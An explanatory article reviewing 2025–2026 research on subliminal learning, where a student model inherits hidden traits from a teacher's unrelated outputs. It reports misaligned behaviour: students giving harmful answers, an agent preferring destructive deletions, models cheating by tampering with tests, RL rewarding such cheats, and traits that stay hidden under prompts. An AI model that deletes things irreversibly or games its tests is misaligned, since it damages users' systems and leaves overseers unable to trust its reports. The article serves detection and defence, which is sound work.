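In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. They prompted GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone.

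According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

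A simplified calculation shows why a shared base model could matter. Suppose the teacher is the student's base model with a small change $\Delta_T$ to its parameters, which gives it the trait. On any text, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by

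$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. This argument doesn't apply if the two models start with unrelated parameters, and it covers only a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies the effect over longer training, in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

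In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits did not pass between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. Tests with dogs and tigers, and with Qwen as the teacher, also showed no clear transfer.

The effect also depends on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank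 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Removing the default system prompt reduced the rank-32 result to 12.9%.

These results make subliminal learning look fragile in open models, and less of a concern for cold starts that update every weight. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to the GPT-4.1 results.

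### An agent that prefers to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's choice of actions can pass through a filter in the same way. They trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. This teacher wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

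The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action. In a second test, the student could investigate first and see the result of each action. The researchers also trained control students, one with a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks and another with a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format.

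| Model | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something in the interactive test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-trained teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that some of the increase in the first column comes from learning to write short plans and commit to an action immediately. But in the interactive test, the student of the deletion-trained teacher still did much more damage than either control.

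The size of the effect is very uncertain, since three training runs gave first-action rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The filter also left this student with only 64 to 245 plans, while the controls kept nearly all 400. The plans averaged about 11 words and contained no tool results, so they were far simpler than most cold-start trajectories. A related bias appeared in only two of 26 cases on a more realistic set of command-line tasks.

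An LLM auditor removed just one of the 1,200 plans that had passed the keyword filter, and the bias remained. The researchers couldn't identify what carried it. The surviving plans actually favoured less consequential actions than the reversible-action teacher's plans did.

Qwen students with 14 and 32 billion parameters also became more destructive, even though the filter kept most of their data. This makes it less likely that the filter created the signal by removing whole groups of tasks.

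Selecting which examples to train on can pass on a trait in at least one setting. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used pairs of better and worse answers, selecting the pairs for which a prompt describing the trait most strengthened a model's preference for the better answer. Training on these pairs passed the trait even to unrelated models. The selection was deliberate, but the result suggests that a biased judge could influence a student through its choice of demonstrations.

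### How closely a student resembles its teacher

Ordinary working habits also pass from teacher to student. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen-based coding agent that had learned from Claude's trajectories. To measure how much their actions differed, Oderinwale used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

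Here $p$ and $q$ are the two agents' action frequencies and $H$ is entropy in bits. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no actions in common. It was 0.25 for this pair, compared with 0.52 between generations of the same model family. The student used the teacher's whole range of actions but varied them less, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. Both agents were also unusual in running a test straight after creating a file.

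Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed, but the evidence is thin. The student's successful attempts shared 0.204 of the teacher's tool patterns and its failures shared 0.193, a gap that differences between the tasks could easily explain. Oderinwale also doesn't compare the student with the Qwen model before training, so some of the resemblance may not come from the demonstrations.

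### The risk of a closely related teacher

A teacher related to the student may produce demonstrations that the student can reproduce more easily, but it may also be more likely to pass on hidden traits. The most closely related teacher is an earlier or later version of the same model. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write demonstrations for R1, and Alibaba's search team reuses its own RL-trained agent. Both approaches save work, but they also create the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest.

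The agent experiments only partly support choosing a teacher unrelated to the student. In the deletion test, the Llama teacher's bias raised destructive choices by 34 points in an identical Llama student but by only 9 points in a Qwen student. But in a smaller test of preferences among shell commands, the Qwen student picked up more of the Llama teacher's bias, with a gain of 45 points compared with 25 for the identical Llama student.

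Using an unrelated teacher also doesn't stop students from learning bad behaviour that is visible in the data. In the Countdown experiment, the Qwen models learned to cheat from o4-mini. A developer can reduce the risk from a related teacher by testing it for unwanted behaviour before collecting demonstrations, instead of relying on filters afterwards. No experiment here measures both how well students learn from a teacher and how many hidden traits they inherit, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

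### What RL does to an inherited habit

As with tool use, RL strengthens an unwanted habit if attempts with it earn rewards more often than attempts without it. It therefore strengthens cheating that passes the tests and weakens habits that cause failures. It doesn't directly strengthen or weaken a habit that doesn't affect the reward, such as a preference for deleting files when the checker accepts the result whether or not they are deleted.

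RL can reinforce a cheat even when the student rarely uses it. If a student cheats in 0.1% of attempts and makes eight attempts at each of 4,000 problems, it will cheat about 32 times. If the other seven attempts at a problem fail, GRPO reinforces the cheat as strongly as it would an honest solution.

Khalifa and colleagues reduced cheating during RL by lowering the reward whenever the model tampered with a file, and its honest performance kept improving. Telling the model not to edit the tests also reduced cheating, but the stricter version cut honest solutions to zero. The deletion experiment had no RL stage, so it is unknown whether that bias would survive one.

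RL can also spread a habit beyond the situation where it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces frequent goblin metaphors in its GPT-5 models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, goblins also became more common in responses without the personality. OpenAI later found many examples that mentioned goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, which suggests how reusing a model's outputs can pass a habit to its successor.

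A judge that scores attempts during RL may also pass hidden traits of its own to the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gave judges a favourite animal and had them score students' lists of numbers or made-up words. The preference reached the student in 17 of 46 valid settings, although the student saw none of the judge's writing. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

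### Testing the trained student

Tests for inherited habits must use situations where the habit would change what the agent does. The deletion bias appeared in ambiguous tasks, although the same students almost always obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. To check for cheating, developers can use tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Developers can also detect tampering by comparing the test files before and after each attempt.

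Testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a habit that appears in 1% of attempts, and about 3,000 for one that appears in 0.1%. Early tests can therefore miss a rare habit, and developers should repeat them during RL, when the habit may become common. Tracking the reward isn't enough, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rising rewards can hide a growing share of cheating.

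The prompt can also hide a trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen students, each trained on numbers generated by the previous one. Mentions of owls fell from 55.6% of answers in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait. Tests should therefore include the prompts used in training as well as those the agent will see in use. Such measurements can add evidence, but they required other models with the same trait for comparison, so developers had to know which trait to look for.
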